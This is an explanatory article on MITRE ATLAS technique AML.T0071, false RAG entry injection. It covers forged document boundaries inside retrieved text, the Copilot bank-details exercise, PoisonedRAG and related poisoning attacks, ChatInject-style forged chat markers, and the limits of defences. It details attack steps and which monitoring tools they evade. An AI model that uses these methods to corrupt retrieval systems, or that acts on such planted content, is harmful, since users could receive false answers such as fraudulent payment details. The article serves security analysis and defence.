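# False RAG Entry Injection (MITRE ATLAS AML.T0071)

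## What is false RAG entry injection, and how does MITRE ATLAS define it?

False RAG entry injection is an attack on AI systems that search a collection of documents before they answer a question. The attacker adds text to an ordinary document or email, formatted so that the system's language model reads part of it as a separate document. That separate document is not in the collection, but the model may still base its answer on it. MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, lists the technique as AML.T0071 in ATLAS, its public catalogue of attacks on AI systems.

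### Retrieval-augmented generation

A language model on its own has only the knowledge it picked up in training. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2025) lists a lack of up-to-date knowledge and hallucination, the confident invention of facts, as two of the resulting limits. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) reduces both by giving the model retrieved text to read.

An operator first splits documents into passages and runs each one through an embedding model, which turns it into a vector, a long list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The passages and their vectors go into a database, where each stored item is a RAG entry. When a user asks a question, the system embeds it the same way, ranks the entries by how close their vectors are to the question's (often measured by the cosine of the angle between them), and takes the top *k*, a small number such as five.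 It pastes those passages into the model's prompt along with the question, and the model writes an answer. *RAG Security*, from Lawrence Technological University, points out that anyone who can add a document to the collection can potentially control the output.

The pasting step matters most for this attack. A database keeps its entries as separate records, each with its own title and owner, but the model gets one long text in which only labels or separator marks (delimiters) show where one passage ends and the next begins.

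### ATLAS and its vocabulary

ATLAS stands for Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems. According to *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry by the training firm CyberDefenders, its layout follows that of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional computer intrusions. Attackers' goals, called tactics, run across the top of a grid, and the methods for reaching each goal, called techniques, are listed underneath. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), in release 2026.07, has 16 tactics, from Reconnaissance to Impact. A case study describes one attack step by step, whether by criminals or by researchers staging an exercise, and matches the steps to techniques. A mitigation is a countermeasure that MITRE links to the techniques it should make less effective.

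Techniques also carry a maturity rating, which MITRE introduced in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) set out three levels:

- **Feasible**: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- **Demonstrated**: it has worked in a red-team exercise (an attack that testers carry out with permission) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- **Realized**: a threat actor has used it in a real incident.

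The scale grades only the kind of evidence, so one successful exercise is enough for "Demonstrated", and the label doesn't indicate a success rate. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that users can now filter the grid by maturity to decide which threats to deal with first. They also report that ATLAS has moved to monthly releases, so the details of any entry can go out of date quickly.

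### The entry, claim by claim

MITRE gives false RAG entry injection seven sentences of description and a short data record.

| Field | Value in release 2026.07 |
|---|---|
| Created | 12 March 2025 |
| Last modified | 27 May 2026 |
| Tactic | Defense Evasion only |
| Maturity | Demonstrated |
| Platforms | Generative AI, Agentic AI |
| References | None |

Most techniques in the release share that modification date, so it probably reflects a bulk edit rather than a specific change to this technique. *False RAG Entry Injection* in MITRE D3FEND, the companion catalogue of defences, repeats the definition in slightly different words. The ATLAS entry's reference list is empty, which is not unusual for ATLAS, though the entry on jailbreaking has fourteen references. Readers who want evidence have to look elsewhere, in practice to an exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's assistant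 for office work.

In MITRE's description, the attacker first places content "designed to be interpreted as a document" by the model in a data source that the RAG system ingests. The attacker doesn't need access to the database itself and can use any channel through which the system indexes outside text. MITRE mentions email, shared drives and service-desk tickets under another technique, AML.T0093.

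The system then retrieves the entry that holds the hidden document, and the model treats part of the retrieved text as a separate search result. MITRE says the model treats this text "as a false RAG result", which is slightly inaccurate because the attack depends on the model treating it as a genuine one. The database holds one item both before and after the attack succeeds, and the second document appears only when the model reads the prompt.

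MITRE next states without hedging that the method bypasses data monitoring tools and prevents anyone from deleting the false document directly. It names no tool and cites no test for the first claim. "Bypasses" is a fair word for tools that check just the titles, owners and dates of stored items, because they will find only one ordinary item. A tool that scans the full text of every item will also scan the false document, and whether it raises an alarm depends on what it looks for, so the claim needs testing for tools of that kind.

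The deletion claim is better supported because it follows from the structure. The false document has no record of its own for an administrator to delete. If she notices a strange document in one of the assistant's answers and looks for a file with that title, she won't find one. She has to find the item that contains the text and edit or remove it. That also removes the false document, so the attacker has only gained time.

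The last two sentences are more cautious. Attackers *may* use discovered system keywords to learn how to make a particular model treat text as a RAG entry. MITRE lists that discovery as a separate technique, AML.T0069, with sub-techniques for special characters and for keywords. Attackers *may* also be able to manipulate the false document's metadata, including its title, author and creation date. This changes only the text that the model reads, not the database's own record of who created the item and when.

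This explains why MITRE files the technique under Defense Evasion, the tactic of avoiding detection. MITRE ATT&CK split its own Defense Evasion tactic in April 2026, according to its *Updates* (2026), but ATLAS still had the undivided version in release 2026.07.

### Two readings of "false entry"

The description is inconsistent about scope. Its first sentence refers to adversaries introducing "false entries" into a victim's RAG database, which, on its own, would cover any bogus document uploaded as a separate file. The later sentences describe something narrower, a false document "inside of a regular RAG entry".

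The narrower reading is better. On the broad reading, the technique would be hard to tell apart from RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070), yet MITRE lists "false RAG entries" as only one thing that poisoned content may include, alongside misleading information and prompt injections. The claims about monitoring and deletion would also be wrong, because a separate bogus file appears in any listing and an administrator can delete it in one step. It would also be odd for MITRE to file the technique only under Defense Evasion if it involved no concealment.

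A false entry is text inside a real RAG entry, formatted so that the model treats it as a separate retrieved document. The real entry around it is the host entry. The host is real in the sense that the database stores it as a normal item, but the attacker may have written all of it.

### From Zenity's matrix to ATLAS

The technique came to MITRE from Zenity, a company that sells security for workplace AI assistants. On 3 October 2024 Zenity (2024) announced the GenAI Attacks Matrix, an open-source catalogue of attacks on the users of generative AI systems, and named ATLAS as its inspiration. (The project has since become the AI Agents Attack Matrix, according to the readme that Ecosyste.ms' *AI Agents Attack Matrix* (2024) reproduces.)

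A few months later, MITRE in turn added material from Zenity's matrix to ATLAS. Zenity Labs' *Techniques from Zenity's GenAI Attacks Matrix Incorporated into MITRE ATLAS* lists the additions as eight techniques, four sub-techniques and one case study. In the case study, an outsider gets Copilot to give a user the wrong bank details for a supplier. The eight techniques have consecutive identifiers in ATLAS, AML.T0064 to AML.T0071, and the same creation date.

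They overlap because they are largely parts of a single attack. According to Zenity Labs, the two organisations developed the new techniques from the details of the case study. Separate entries cover finding out which sources a system indexes, learning its delimiters, writing the content, planting it, hiding it from people and manipulating the citations in the answer. The company that proposed the technique also supplied the case study behind it and sells protection against attacks of this type, which matters when weighing the evidence.

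Zenity's post describes AML.T0071 more briefly and leaves out the sentences on monitoring tools and deletion. This is weak evidence that MITRE added those claims itself, because the post only summarizes each technique.

### How it differs from its neighbours

A made-up example helps distinguish false RAG entry injection from the three techniques people are most likely to confuse with it. An office has an assistant that answers staff questions from a shared folder. The canteen closes on Fridays, and a prankster wants the assistant to tell everyone it closes on Tuesdays.

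She first writes a note about the canteen that gives the wrong day. She includes the words colleagues would use when they ask, so that a search will rank the note highly. The note is still on her own laptop and has misled nobody. MITRE calls this step Retrieval Content Crafting (AML.T0066) and describes it as writing content "designed to be retrieved by user queries" and to influence a user. It belongs to the Resource Development tactic, which covers preparations.

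If she saves the same note in the shared folder instead, the act is RAG Poisoning (AML.T0070). MITRE lists it under the Persistence tactic, which makes sense because the note stays in the folder, where later queries can retrieve it. Zenity Labs illustrate this kind of attack with a planted answer about who will be Microsoft's next chief executive. Neither lie needs special formatting, because the model is right to treat each one as a retrieved passage, even though its content is false.

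If she leaves the note where it is but replaces the wrong day with an instruction to end each reply with a soup recipe, the technique becomes indirect prompt injection (AML.T0051.001), because the note now contains a command to the model rather than a statement. MITRE places this technique under Execution.

Finally, she puts the wrong day back in the note and removes the soup. The note is in the same folder and makes the same claim as the poisoned one, but she has set the sentence about Tuesdays apart so that the model takes it for a separate notice from the facilities office, dated this morning and found in the same search. This technique, false RAG entry injection, makes the model read the one file in the folder as two documents. Only the layout differs from the poisoned note, but it gives the prankster a second apparent source, with an author and a date of her choosing.

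One attack can fit several of these labels. Saving the final note in the folder was also RAG poisoning, and if the fake notice contained an order to the assistant, it would be indirect prompt injection too. It is less clear whether a false entry containing only a false statement is a prompt injection. The lack of any instruction to the model counts against it, but MITRE writes of learning how to "instruct" a model to treat content as a RAG entry, as if the layout were a kind of command. MITRE defines indirect injection as prompts that reach the model through a separate data channel, which is loose enough to allow either answer. This matters in practice because a filter that checks only for orders addressed to the model could miss the fake canteen notice.

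## How can part of one document pass for a separate document?

The prompt is a single sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), and the delimiters between entries are ordinary text, such as a number, a heading or a blank line. The author of an entry can type the same delimiters, so one entry can look like two in the prompt even though it is still a single entry in the database.

*CleanBase* (2026), a paper on finding malicious documents in RAG databases, describes how a typical system joins the question and the retrieved documents into one prompt. This removes the boundaries between records unless the software marks them in the text.

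### An old fault with a new kind of reader

Programmers know this problem from other formats, where a program can mistake data for structure because the data contains a separator. In a table saved as plain text, commas often separate the columns, so a company name like "Smith, Jones" is split across two columns if the program that saved the file didn't mark that comma as part of the name. In SQL injection, a long-standing attack on databases, someone types characters into a web form that the database reads as the end of a value and the start of a command.

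The comparison is imperfect because a spreadsheet program follows a fixed grammar, so a programmer can check whether a comma separates two columns. A language model has no such grammar for retrieved passages and relies on learned patterns of how documents tend to start. Nobody can therefore tell from the text alone whether an imitation will work, since a slightly wrong one may succeed and a perfect one may fail.

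If two real entries produce exactly the same prompt as one host entry with an imitation inside it, even an ideal reader who sees only the prompt can't tell which case it is. *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and Wang, 2026) proves this for a closely related question, whether several records go back to one origin or to many. A rule that reads only the text can always recover the grouping if, and only if, identical texts never come from different groupings. In practice an imitation will often leave clues. For example, if the software numbers the entries, an attacker who doesn't know where the host will rank may give the imitation the wrong number, though the model still has to detect the mistake.

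### What has to go right at each step

The system first has to ingest the host document with the imitation intact. Software that strips headings or line breaks when converting a file to plain text may accidentally destroy the false boundary.

Long documents go into the database in pieces. In tests reported in *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that a piece length of 128 tokens worked well for ordinary use, and that earlier poisoning attacks lost much of their force because the splitting broke up the planted text. If the cut falls in the middle of a false entry, one piece gets the imitation heading and the other gets the claim. If it falls exactly at the heading, the false entry becomes a real one with its own identifier, and the attack turns into ordinary RAG poisoning.

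The host document has to rank in the top *k* for the attacker's target question, the same retrieval condition that PoisonedRAG has to meet. A single vector represents the whole host, so cover text on another subject makes that vector less similar to the question's. But the host takes up only one of the *k* places however many false entries it contains, while separate bogus documents would need one each.

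The software must insert the host document into the prompt without altering the imitation. The model must then treat the imitation as a separate document and give it some weight, and it may do neither even if the host is retrieved. *Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* (2026), which tests a related attack with forged signals inside documents, reports that splitting the documents probably weakened the attack and that successful retrieval did not guarantee an effect.

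### Five entries that look like eight

Suppose the assistant in the office with the canteen retrieves five entries for each question and puts a line with the word "Sheet" and a title above each one. (The format is invented.) Someone asks which day the canteen closes. The true answer is Friday, but the prankster wants the assistant to say Tuesday. Her note is mostly about the coffee machine, but it also contains three short notices about the canteen, each under its own "Sheet" line.

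| Entry in the database | Sheets the model appears to have | Closing day supported |
|---|---|---|
| Staff handbook | 1 | Friday |
| Kitchen rota | 1 | Friday |
| Bicycle parking | 1 | None |
| Fire drill | 1 | None |
| Coffee machine note (host) | 1 | None |
| False entries inside that note | 3 | Tuesday |

Counting by database record, one source supports Tuesday and two support Friday, but counting by apparent sheet, three support Tuesday and two support Friday. If *a* real entries support the true answer and one host contains *m* false entries, counting apparent entries instead of records raises the false answer's share of the sources that take a position from 1/(1 + *a*) to *m*/(*m* + *a*). Here it rises from 33% to 60%. The false answer has the majority whenever *m* is larger than *a*.

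This is arithmetic, not an experimental result. It assumes that the model accepts all three imitations as separate documents and counts sources at all. Space also limits *m*. If a piece of 128 tokens were split evenly between the cover text and three false entries, each would have about 32 tokens, headings included.

### Do models count documents?

In experiments from 2026, models partly treated pieces of one document as separate documents. In the closest test, Liu and colleagues gave models 160 words from a single source, either as one record or as four records of 40 words, with the same words in the same order. Across four small open-weight models (models anyone can download) and two sets of questions, splitting the text added 10 to 33 percentage points to the probability of the answer it supported. Merging four separate sources into one record lowered that probability by 9 to 32 points.

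Using four records also adds headings and makes the prompt longer, so the researchers ran a stricter version in which both prompts had six slots and the same length, and the words filled either one slot or four. The effect shrank to between 0.6 and 13 points but kept the same direction in all 16 comparisons. In a further test with made-up product reviews, the direction varied between models. Splitting one marketing brief into four records gained 27 points with Phi-4-mini and lost 4 with Mistral-7B.

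In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models a table of facts from a government body and a contradictory one from a social media account. By default, the models tended to favour the government table. When the contradictory table appeared twice, under two different accounts, all 13 switched to favouring it, with an average shift of 34 points. A single table that named both accounts in its heading shifted them by only 6 points. Showing the table twice under the same account shifted them by 30, which suggests that repetition accounted for nearly all of the effect.

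That result weakens the case that false entries are especially dangerous. The prankster might get much of the benefit by repeating herself without imitation headings. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) provides similar evidence. When four models read documents that opposed their initial answer to a yes-or-no question, paraphrases of one document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, while distinct documents changed 63% to 68%. Documents near the start of the prompt also had more influence, so the host's rank matters even after it reaches the top *k*.

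In all these experiments, the researchers' own software set the boundaries between documents. None of them tested whether a model accepts a fake boundary written inside a record. They do indicate how useful a false entry could be to an attacker if the model accepts it.

### What a forged title, author or date could add

A false entry can also name a source. In experiments by Schuster and colleagues, all 13 models preferred information with a named source to information without one, and overall they ranked governments first, newspapers second, and private individuals and social media accounts last. The sources were all fictional, so the models were responding to the kind of source each name suggested. A notice "from the facilities office" would probably influence a model more than the same sentence in an anonymous note, at least until other entries repeat the opposite.

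The evidence on dates is more mixed. In *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) asked seven models to sort search results, then added invented publication dates and asked again. Every model moved passages with newer dates up the list, and one passage rose 95 places. The models tested, including GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B, are now old.

*Collection-Date Assignment Redirects Answers in Temporal QA* (Oh, Jwa and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models as well. The researchers gave each model an older and a newer version of a Wikipedia page and swapped only their supposed collection dates. When the older version carried the date in the question, the accuracy of five open-weight models fell by 38 to 51 points. Telling the models to ignore collection dates hardly helped. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, however, lost at most 2.3 points in the Wikipedia test,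 which is within the range of chance, so the effect of a forged date on small models can't be assumed to hold for today's leading ones. Whether the leading models resist repeated or split records equally well is unknown, since Liu and colleagues and Schuster and colleagues tested only open-weight models.

A date may also matter less than a plain statement about validity. Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (*Stale-Document Poisoning*, 2026) kept an old document fixed and changed only the date on which the model was supposedly answering, which made little difference. When they added an explicit statement of when the old guidance had stopped applying to the prompt, the larger models switched to the right answer in 47 to 50 of 50 cases. Such a statement works through its content, so it doesn't need a false document boundary.

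Some systems rank sources by rule instead of relying on the model's general impressions. When documents from different periods disagree, the system in *ConflictRAG* (2026) ranks them by date, latest first. It can take the date from metadata or have a language model extract it from the text. Metadata from the database would give the host document's real date, so a forged date in the text would have no effect, but a date extracted from the text could be one the attacker chose. Yao, Zhang and Bi (2026) found in *AuthorityBench* that filtering documents by the authority of their source made RAG answers considerably more accurate, but a filter that took the source's name from the passage itself would be open to forgery in the same way.

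### Which monitoring tools does it evade?

Whether MITRE's claim about data monitoring tools holds depends on what a tool examines. MITRE D3FEND has not yet linked the technique to any files, logs or other objects that a defender could watch, so it doesn't show which tools the claim covers. The following division is based on how the technique works, not on product tests.

| Kind of tool | What it examines | What it can find |
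|---|---|---|
| File inventory | Titles, owners and dates of stored items | The host only |
| Access or retrieval log | Identifiers of items that someone opened or the system retrieved | The host only |
| Duplicate detector for whole entries | One vector per entry | The host, as a single entry |
| Content scanner | The full text of each item | The host and the false entries |
| Prompt log | Everything the model received | The host and the false entries |

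The claim holds for the first three. A false entry has no identifier, owner or access history of its own, so a tool that relies on those can't flag it. The duplicate detector is the least obvious case. Three bogus files with nearly the same text would form a suspicious cluster, but the same three notices inside one host document share a single vector, so the detector has no second entry to compare it with.

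A content scanner receives the false entry but has difficulty recognising it. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for instructions hidden in web pages, includes an optional cleaning step that neutralises off-screen text and removes invisible characters but leaves visible text alone. That step would catch a false entry in invisible type, but the prankster's notices would pass because they are in ordinary type and contain no links or commands. A scanner would do better to look for the assistant's own "Sheet" line in places where only a document's author could have written it.

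The logs are more useful together. If the retrieval log lists five identifiers for an answer but the prompt log appears to contain eight documents, the mismatch reveals the attack.

### Can an administrator delete it?

An administrator can remove the false entry only by deleting or editing its host document, so her main task is finding that document, which can take little work. If the system logged the entries it retrieved for the bad answer, she has five to read. Without such a log, a full-text search for a sentence from the false entry should find the document, provided that the database stores the text as its author wrote it.

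Citations can help the reader find the host document if the software builds them from record identifiers, but if the model writes them from what it has read, they may mislead the reader by giving the forged title, which matches nothing in the database.

Copies are a bigger obstacle than the missing identifier. Many systems let neighbouring pieces of a document overlap, so the same false entry can appear in two database entries, and deleting one leaves the other. Email is worse, because every reply that quotes the message may contain another copy. She has to remove the pieces from the search index as well as the original file from the shared folder, or the assistant may keep retrieving the deleted note. If the attacker added the false entry to a document the office needs, such as the staff handbook, she will have to edit that document and index it again.

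## Has the technique been shown to work, and what does RAG poisoning research add?

In 2024 Zenity got Microsoft 365 Copilot to give a user the wrong bank details by sending an email that contained a false RAG entry. The email also contained instructions to the model, so it is unclear how much the false entry contributed. Studies of RAG poisoning measure success far more carefully, but most of them plant whole texts and don't fake a boundary between retrieved entries.

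### The Copilot exercise

MITRE catalogues the exercise as case study AML.CS0026 and dates it to 8 August 2024. On that day Michael Bargury, Zenity's co-founder and chief technology officer, presented his attacks on Copilot at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas.

In the scenario, an employee is about to pay a supplier and asks Copilot for the supplier's bank details. An attacker outside the company has already sent her an email that gives the attacker's own bank account as the supplier's. Copilot retrieves the email and presents that account as the answer, with a reassuring citation. The attacker doesn't need a user account at the company. The employee doesn't have to open the email, because Copilot indexed every message that reached an inbox.

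MITRE breaks the attack into fourteen steps, numbered S00 to S13.

| Steps | What happened |
|---|---|
| S00–S01 | Zenity learned that Copilot indexes unopened email and used the product to develop the attack |
| S02–S03 | It probed Copilot for the delimiters, labels and function names used in its prompts |
| S04–S05 | It wrote text that a question about the supplier would retrieve, and refined its instructions by trial and error on a separate copy of Copilot |
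| S06–S08 | It sent the email with the malicious part obscured, and Copilot indexed it |
| S09 | A label made the retrieved text look like a snippet of a real document (AML.T0071) |
| S10–S12 | Instructions in the same email directed Copilot to use only this source and to cite it in a set way |
| S13 | Hypothetical: the victim pays the wrong account |

Nobody reported losing money. MITRE classes the case as an exercise, and the last step of the case study describes only what would happen if the victim made the transfer. When Zenity Labs write that a victim "unknowingly transfers funds", they are describing the scenario. Lazzaro (2024), in *Microsoft's AI Copilot can be weaponized as an 'automated phishing machine'*, described Bargury's demonstrations as proofs of concept rather than evidence that hackers were widely using Copilot this way.

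### How much did the false entry contribute?

MITRE gives two explanations for why Copilot treated the attacker's content as a retrieved document. At step S09, it says the label made the email's text look like part of a document, but in its summary of the case it credits the prompt injection. Both could be true, since the label and the instructions were in the same email. To separate their effects, Zenity would have had to send a version without the label. MITRE doesn't record any such comparison or how many attempts succeeded.

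The instructions make it especially hard to judge how much the label contributed. They directed Copilot to disregard every other source, so the false entry didn't have to outweigh a genuine record of the supplier's account. They also referred to the preferred source by Copilot's internal name for an email. If the model followed them literally, it relied on the email as an email and may never have treated the snippet as a separate document.

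Zenity Labs' earlier demonstration, *RAG Poisoning*, suggests that an attacker can plant a false answer without forging a document boundary. A fictional employee puts the wrong name for Microsoft's next chief executive in an ordinary Word file, with no second document inside it, and shares the file with a colleague. Copilot then gives the colleague that name, even if he hasn't accepted or opened the file.

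Researchers found the same weakness independently. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) describes attacks in which someone inside a company shares a seemingly legitimate document that causes Copilot to give other employees wrong answers. Some of the documents included a statement that they took precedence over others. The paper's title refers to the "confused deputy", a long-standing security term for a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its permissions.

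The 2024 email hid the answer's source better. In the earlier demonstration, Copilot showed where the answer came from, and the author's name was visible on the file, which Zenity Labs admitted "might raise some questions". Bargury claimed to have solved that problem by Black Hat. According to Schwartz (2024), in *How to Weaponize Microsoft Copilot for Cyberattackers*, he said the answer still pointed to valid information that the victim had created, with no sign of a different source. But MITRE attributes the misleading citation to step S12, a separate technique, so this improvement doesn't show what the false entry can do either.

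The exercise offers some support for MITRE's claim about monitoring tools. Bargury told Schwartz that his team had found ten security mechanisms in Copilot, which scanned inputs, outputs and many steps in between. The attack still succeeded, so it evidently got past some scanning of content as well as of titles and owners. The false entry may not be the reason, because Zenity had also obscured the malicious part of the email and tuned the wording by trial and error.

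### Microsoft's response and the other ATLAS cases

Microsoft initially said, in a statement that MITRE reproduces, that it was investigating the reports and continuously improving its systems. Lazzaro reported that Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response also said the company was working with Bargury to address the vulnerabilities. Neither statement confirmed a fix. MITRE does record a fix for a later Zenity exercise against Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building AI agents. The original prompts from that exercise no longer work, although others might.

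Microsoft (2025) later described a layered defense against indirect prompt injection that combines detectors, which can miss attacks, with fixed rules, such as blocking known methods of smuggling data out. Microsoft also documents classifiers in Microsoft 365 Copilot that detect and block injected prompts at several layers. These measures may well stop the 2024 email, which was full of instructions. But the rules against data theft wouldn't help by themselves, because a wrong account number in an answer takes no data out of the company.

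Among the ATLAS case studies numbered AML.CS0009 to AML.CS0063, only AML.CS0026 uses false RAG entry injection. AML.CS0059 also describes an attack on Copilot by email, but MITRE lists RAG poisoning among its techniques and not false RAG entry injection. According to MITRE, researchers disguised their instructions as ordinary business text to evade Microsoft's injection classifier. Copilot indexed the email, retrieved it during a later conversation and put sensitive data into the address of an image, which the user's software then tried to fetch. An attacker could therefore take control of Copilot's answers through email without injecting a false entry.

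### PoisonedRAG: how often does planted text work?

One staged success can't establish a success rate. Zou and colleagues tried to measure one with PoisonedRAG, an attack they published in 2024 and presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The ATLAS entry for false RAG entry injection doesn't cite PoisonedRAG, which belongs under RAG poisoning because it adds each malicious text to the database as a separate entry.

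The attacker picks a question and the wrong answer she wants the system to give, then adds a few texts to the collection. She can't read the existing collection or see inside the language model. In the harder black-box version, she knows nothing about the embedding model that ranks passages. In the white-box version, she has that model's parameters and can use them to tune her texts.

Each text has to meet two conditions. The retrieval condition is that it ranks among the top *k* passages for the target question. The generation condition is that the language model gives the target answer when it reads the text. Zou and colleagues built each malicious text *P* from two parts, one for each condition:

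*P* = *S* + *I*

Part *I* makes the false claim. The researchers had a language model write it in about 30 words, checked whether it produced the wanted answer, and asked for another version if it didn't. Part *S* gets the text retrieved. In the black-box version, *S* is the target question itself, since few texts resemble the question more closely. In the white-box version, the researchers adjusted *S* word by word to raise its similarity score.

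Zenity's planted email had a similar design, with the expected question followed by a false answer. This is the strongest link between the two pieces of work. PoisonedRAG shows on a large scale that RAG systems retrieve such text and repeat its false answers, and a false entry depends on both steps.

The researchers used three standard question-answering collections: Natural Questions, with about 2.7 million texts, HotpotQA, with 5.2 million, and MS-MARCO, with 8.8 million. They attacked 100 questions in each and added five malicious texts per question. With Google's PaLM 2, the black-box attack success rate (the share of target questions that get the attacker's answer) was 97% on Natural Questions, 99% on HotpotQA and 91% on MS-MARCO. The size of the collection offered little protection, because a malicious text has to rank above only the passages that are close to the question.

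These rates come from models that are now outdated and a setting that favoured the attacker. The system retrieved five passages and the attacker had added five, so her texts often filled every place and the model had no true passage to compare them with. A host entry fills only one of the five places, so we can infer little from these rates about how often a single host would succeed, even if the model accepted every forged boundary in it.

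Zou and colleagues also tested four defences:

- Rewording the user's question before the search lowered the black-box success rate on Natural Questions from 97% to 87%.
- Flagging text that a language model finds improbable caught too few malicious texts without also flagging many clean ones, because a language model had written the false claims in fluent prose.
- Removing exact duplicates had no effect, because the five texts for a question all differed.
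- Retrieving 50 passages instead of five helped most, but the black-box attack still succeeded on 41% of the HotpotQA questions.

The last result is the most useful for judging false entries, because it shows that a planted claim doesn't need a majority of the retrieved passages. With 50 places, the five malicious texts made up at most a tenth of what the model read, but they still determined the answer in two cases out of five. Many of the other passages may not have addressed the question, though, so the result doesn't show that a planted claim can beat a majority that contradicts it.

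### One text instead of five

Later attacks are closer to the case of a single host entry. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced CorruptRAG, which adds only one text per question. The text presents the true answer as outdated and the false one as current, which is consistent with what Ahmed and colleagues found about explicit statements of validity.

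In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues argued that existing attacks either needed several documents, which made them easier to notice, or worked well only on simple questions. Their attack, AuthChain, uses one document, written to look like an authoritative source, that supplies a connected chain of evidence for a question involving several facts. Across six language models, it succeeded more often than the earlier attacks they compared it with.

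AuthChain's use of authority is relevant because MITRE says an attacker may be able to forge a false entry's author and title. The result suggests that signs of authority can help a false claim succeed even in an ordinary entry, so an attacker who can write "according to the ministry" in a sentence may gain little from putting the ministry's name in a forged heading.

Injecting one text is still less effective than injecting five. Lawrence Technological University says on the project page for its own attack, VENOM, that CorruptRAG and AuthChain fall far short of the upper bound. It attributes the gap to the model's existing knowledge, since a model that learned the true answer in training and strongly favours it may still give that answer after retrieving one contrary passage. VENOM tries to close the gap with a passage that both supports the wrong answer and discredits the true one. The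 page also claims that earlier attacks only supported the wrong answer, which is an overstatement because CorruptRAG's text already described the correct answer as outdated.

No model learned a company's private facts, such as a small supplier's bank details or the office canteen's closing day, in training, so it has no learned answer to counter a planted one. Tests on encyclopedic questions, which models can often answer correctly from training, may therefore understate the danger for such facts.

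A broader comparison, *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), gives reason to doubt the highest figures. Zhang and colleagues tested 13 attacks and 7 defences on five standard datasets and ten expanded versions of them. The attacks did well on the standard datasets but much worse on the expanded ones, and none of the defences was robust. Hu and colleagues' tests with split documents also cast doubt on the highest figures.

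All these attacks are limited as evidence for AML.T0071 because their texts are real RAG entries. High success rates show that a system can retrieve false text and that a model can base its answer on it, but not whether the model would treat an entry boundary written by the attacker as genuine.

### Experiments with forged boundaries

Most of the evidence on that point comes from attacks on other kinds of boundary. Two more ATLAS case studies contain examples, although MITRE files them under other techniques. In AML.CS0038, a researcher sent a long email to a user of Google's Gemini assistant. A line in the email described everything before it as an introduction and presented an instruction as the real content. When the user asked about the email, Gemini acted on the instruction. On the next request, it searched the user's files and brought a private document into the chat.

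AML.CS0051 involves a more elaborate forgery. Researchers attacked OpenClaw, an AI agent that can browse the web and run commands on its user's computer. They first found the character sequences that mark the parts of its prompt. Then they made a web page containing a fake ending, followed by a fake message from the user and fake reasoning by the model. When a user asked OpenClaw to summarize the page, it ran the researchers' script, which gave them lasting control over the agent.

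The OpenClaw case is good evidence that a model can act on forged structure in retrieved material. It has the same weakness as the Copilot exercise, because the fake message was also an order and MITRE reports no test of the same order without the forged markers.

Chang, Jun and Lee (2025) made that comparison in *ChatInject*. They used two benchmarks in which an AI agent reads material from its tools, such as emails or web pages, and some of the material contains an attacker's instruction. They tested the instruction as plain text and then wrapped in an imitation of the markers that separate messages in a model's chat format. With the imitation markers, the attack's average success rate rose from 5% to 32% on AgentDojo and from 15% to 46% on InjecAgent. A version that imitated a conversation of several turns reached 52% on InjecAgent.

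Forged boundaries can therefore have a large effect by themselves, at least on 2025 models. The effect is probably smaller for false RAG entries. A model learns in training to treat its chat markers as the start of a new speaker, and to give a user's message more authority than a web page. It has no such training for the "Sheet" line in the canteen example. Even a perfect imitation would give the prankster's notice only the authority of another retrieved document, which her note already had.

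*Document-Authored Control-Signal Impersonation* has a closer setting, but its attacker forges signals that imitate the system's controls so that the model will obey them. A false entry imitates a source instead, so the prankster only needs the model to count her notice as one more document that gives Tuesday as the closing day.

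## Which defences does ATLAS list, and how well do such defences work?

ATLAS release 2026.07 lists one mitigation for false RAG entry injection, Generative AI Guardrails (AML.M0020), with one line of advice. Researchers have built defences that target the mechanism more directly. The most promising makes the model answer from each database entry separately, which would stop one entry from counting as several. Nobody appears to have tested any of these defences against a false entry.

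### The mitigation in ATLAS

MITRE advises operators to validate retrieved documents and "block nested false entries, malicious instructions, and unsupported content". It created the mitigation and the technique on the same day, 12 March 2025, but probably linked them much later. On 19 May 2026, PromptRiskDB, an independent website that republishes ATLAS data, listed no mitigations for false RAG entry injection. The site doesn't give the release it copied, so its data may already have been out of date. MITRE revised the mitigation on 31 July 2026, and its advice for this technique closely matches the revised text, so it most likely added the link in July. The list of mitigations may have changed since then.

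MITRE defines guardrails as controls that check what passes between users, tools and models. Some follow fixed rules, such as a list of forbidden strings. Others use AI, such as a second language model that reviews the first one's answers. MITRE gives eight types as examples, three of which are relevant here.

Retrieval guardrails check documents before they enter the prompt. MITRE suggests looking for untrusted sources, malicious instructions, irrelevant text and sensitive data. The prankster's canteen note would pass all four checks, because it comes from a colleague, contains no instructions, is about the canteen and includes no sensitive data. MITRE's longer text doesn't mention forged document boundaries, so the only guidance on them is the phrase "nested false entries" in the one-line advice.

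Groundedness checks compare an answer with trusted source material, which works against a model that invents facts. But if that material is the same collection that holds the host entry, the false answer counts as grounded because a stored document supports it.

Tool guardrails can require a person's approval before an AI agent does something irreversible. That would help if the agent made the bank transfer, but in the Copilot scenario the employee makes it after reading the answer.

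MITRE also recommends logging guardrail decisions, but it cites this mitigation as AML.M0021, which covers written guidelines for the model. The correct identifier for logging is AML.M0024.

### How would a checker recognise a nested entry?

An obvious defence is to search every entry for the system's own delimiter, such as the "Sheet" line in the office example. This is easy and rarely flags legitimate documents. But a model may also accept an imitation that differs from the real delimiter, and a rule loose enough to catch every plausible imitation would also catch many ordinary documents. A forwarded email contains a second sender, subject and date, and minutes often have notices attached. A checker that blocked such documents would make the assistant useless for email. The checker has to determine whether the inner document is *false*, and it can't do that from the layout.

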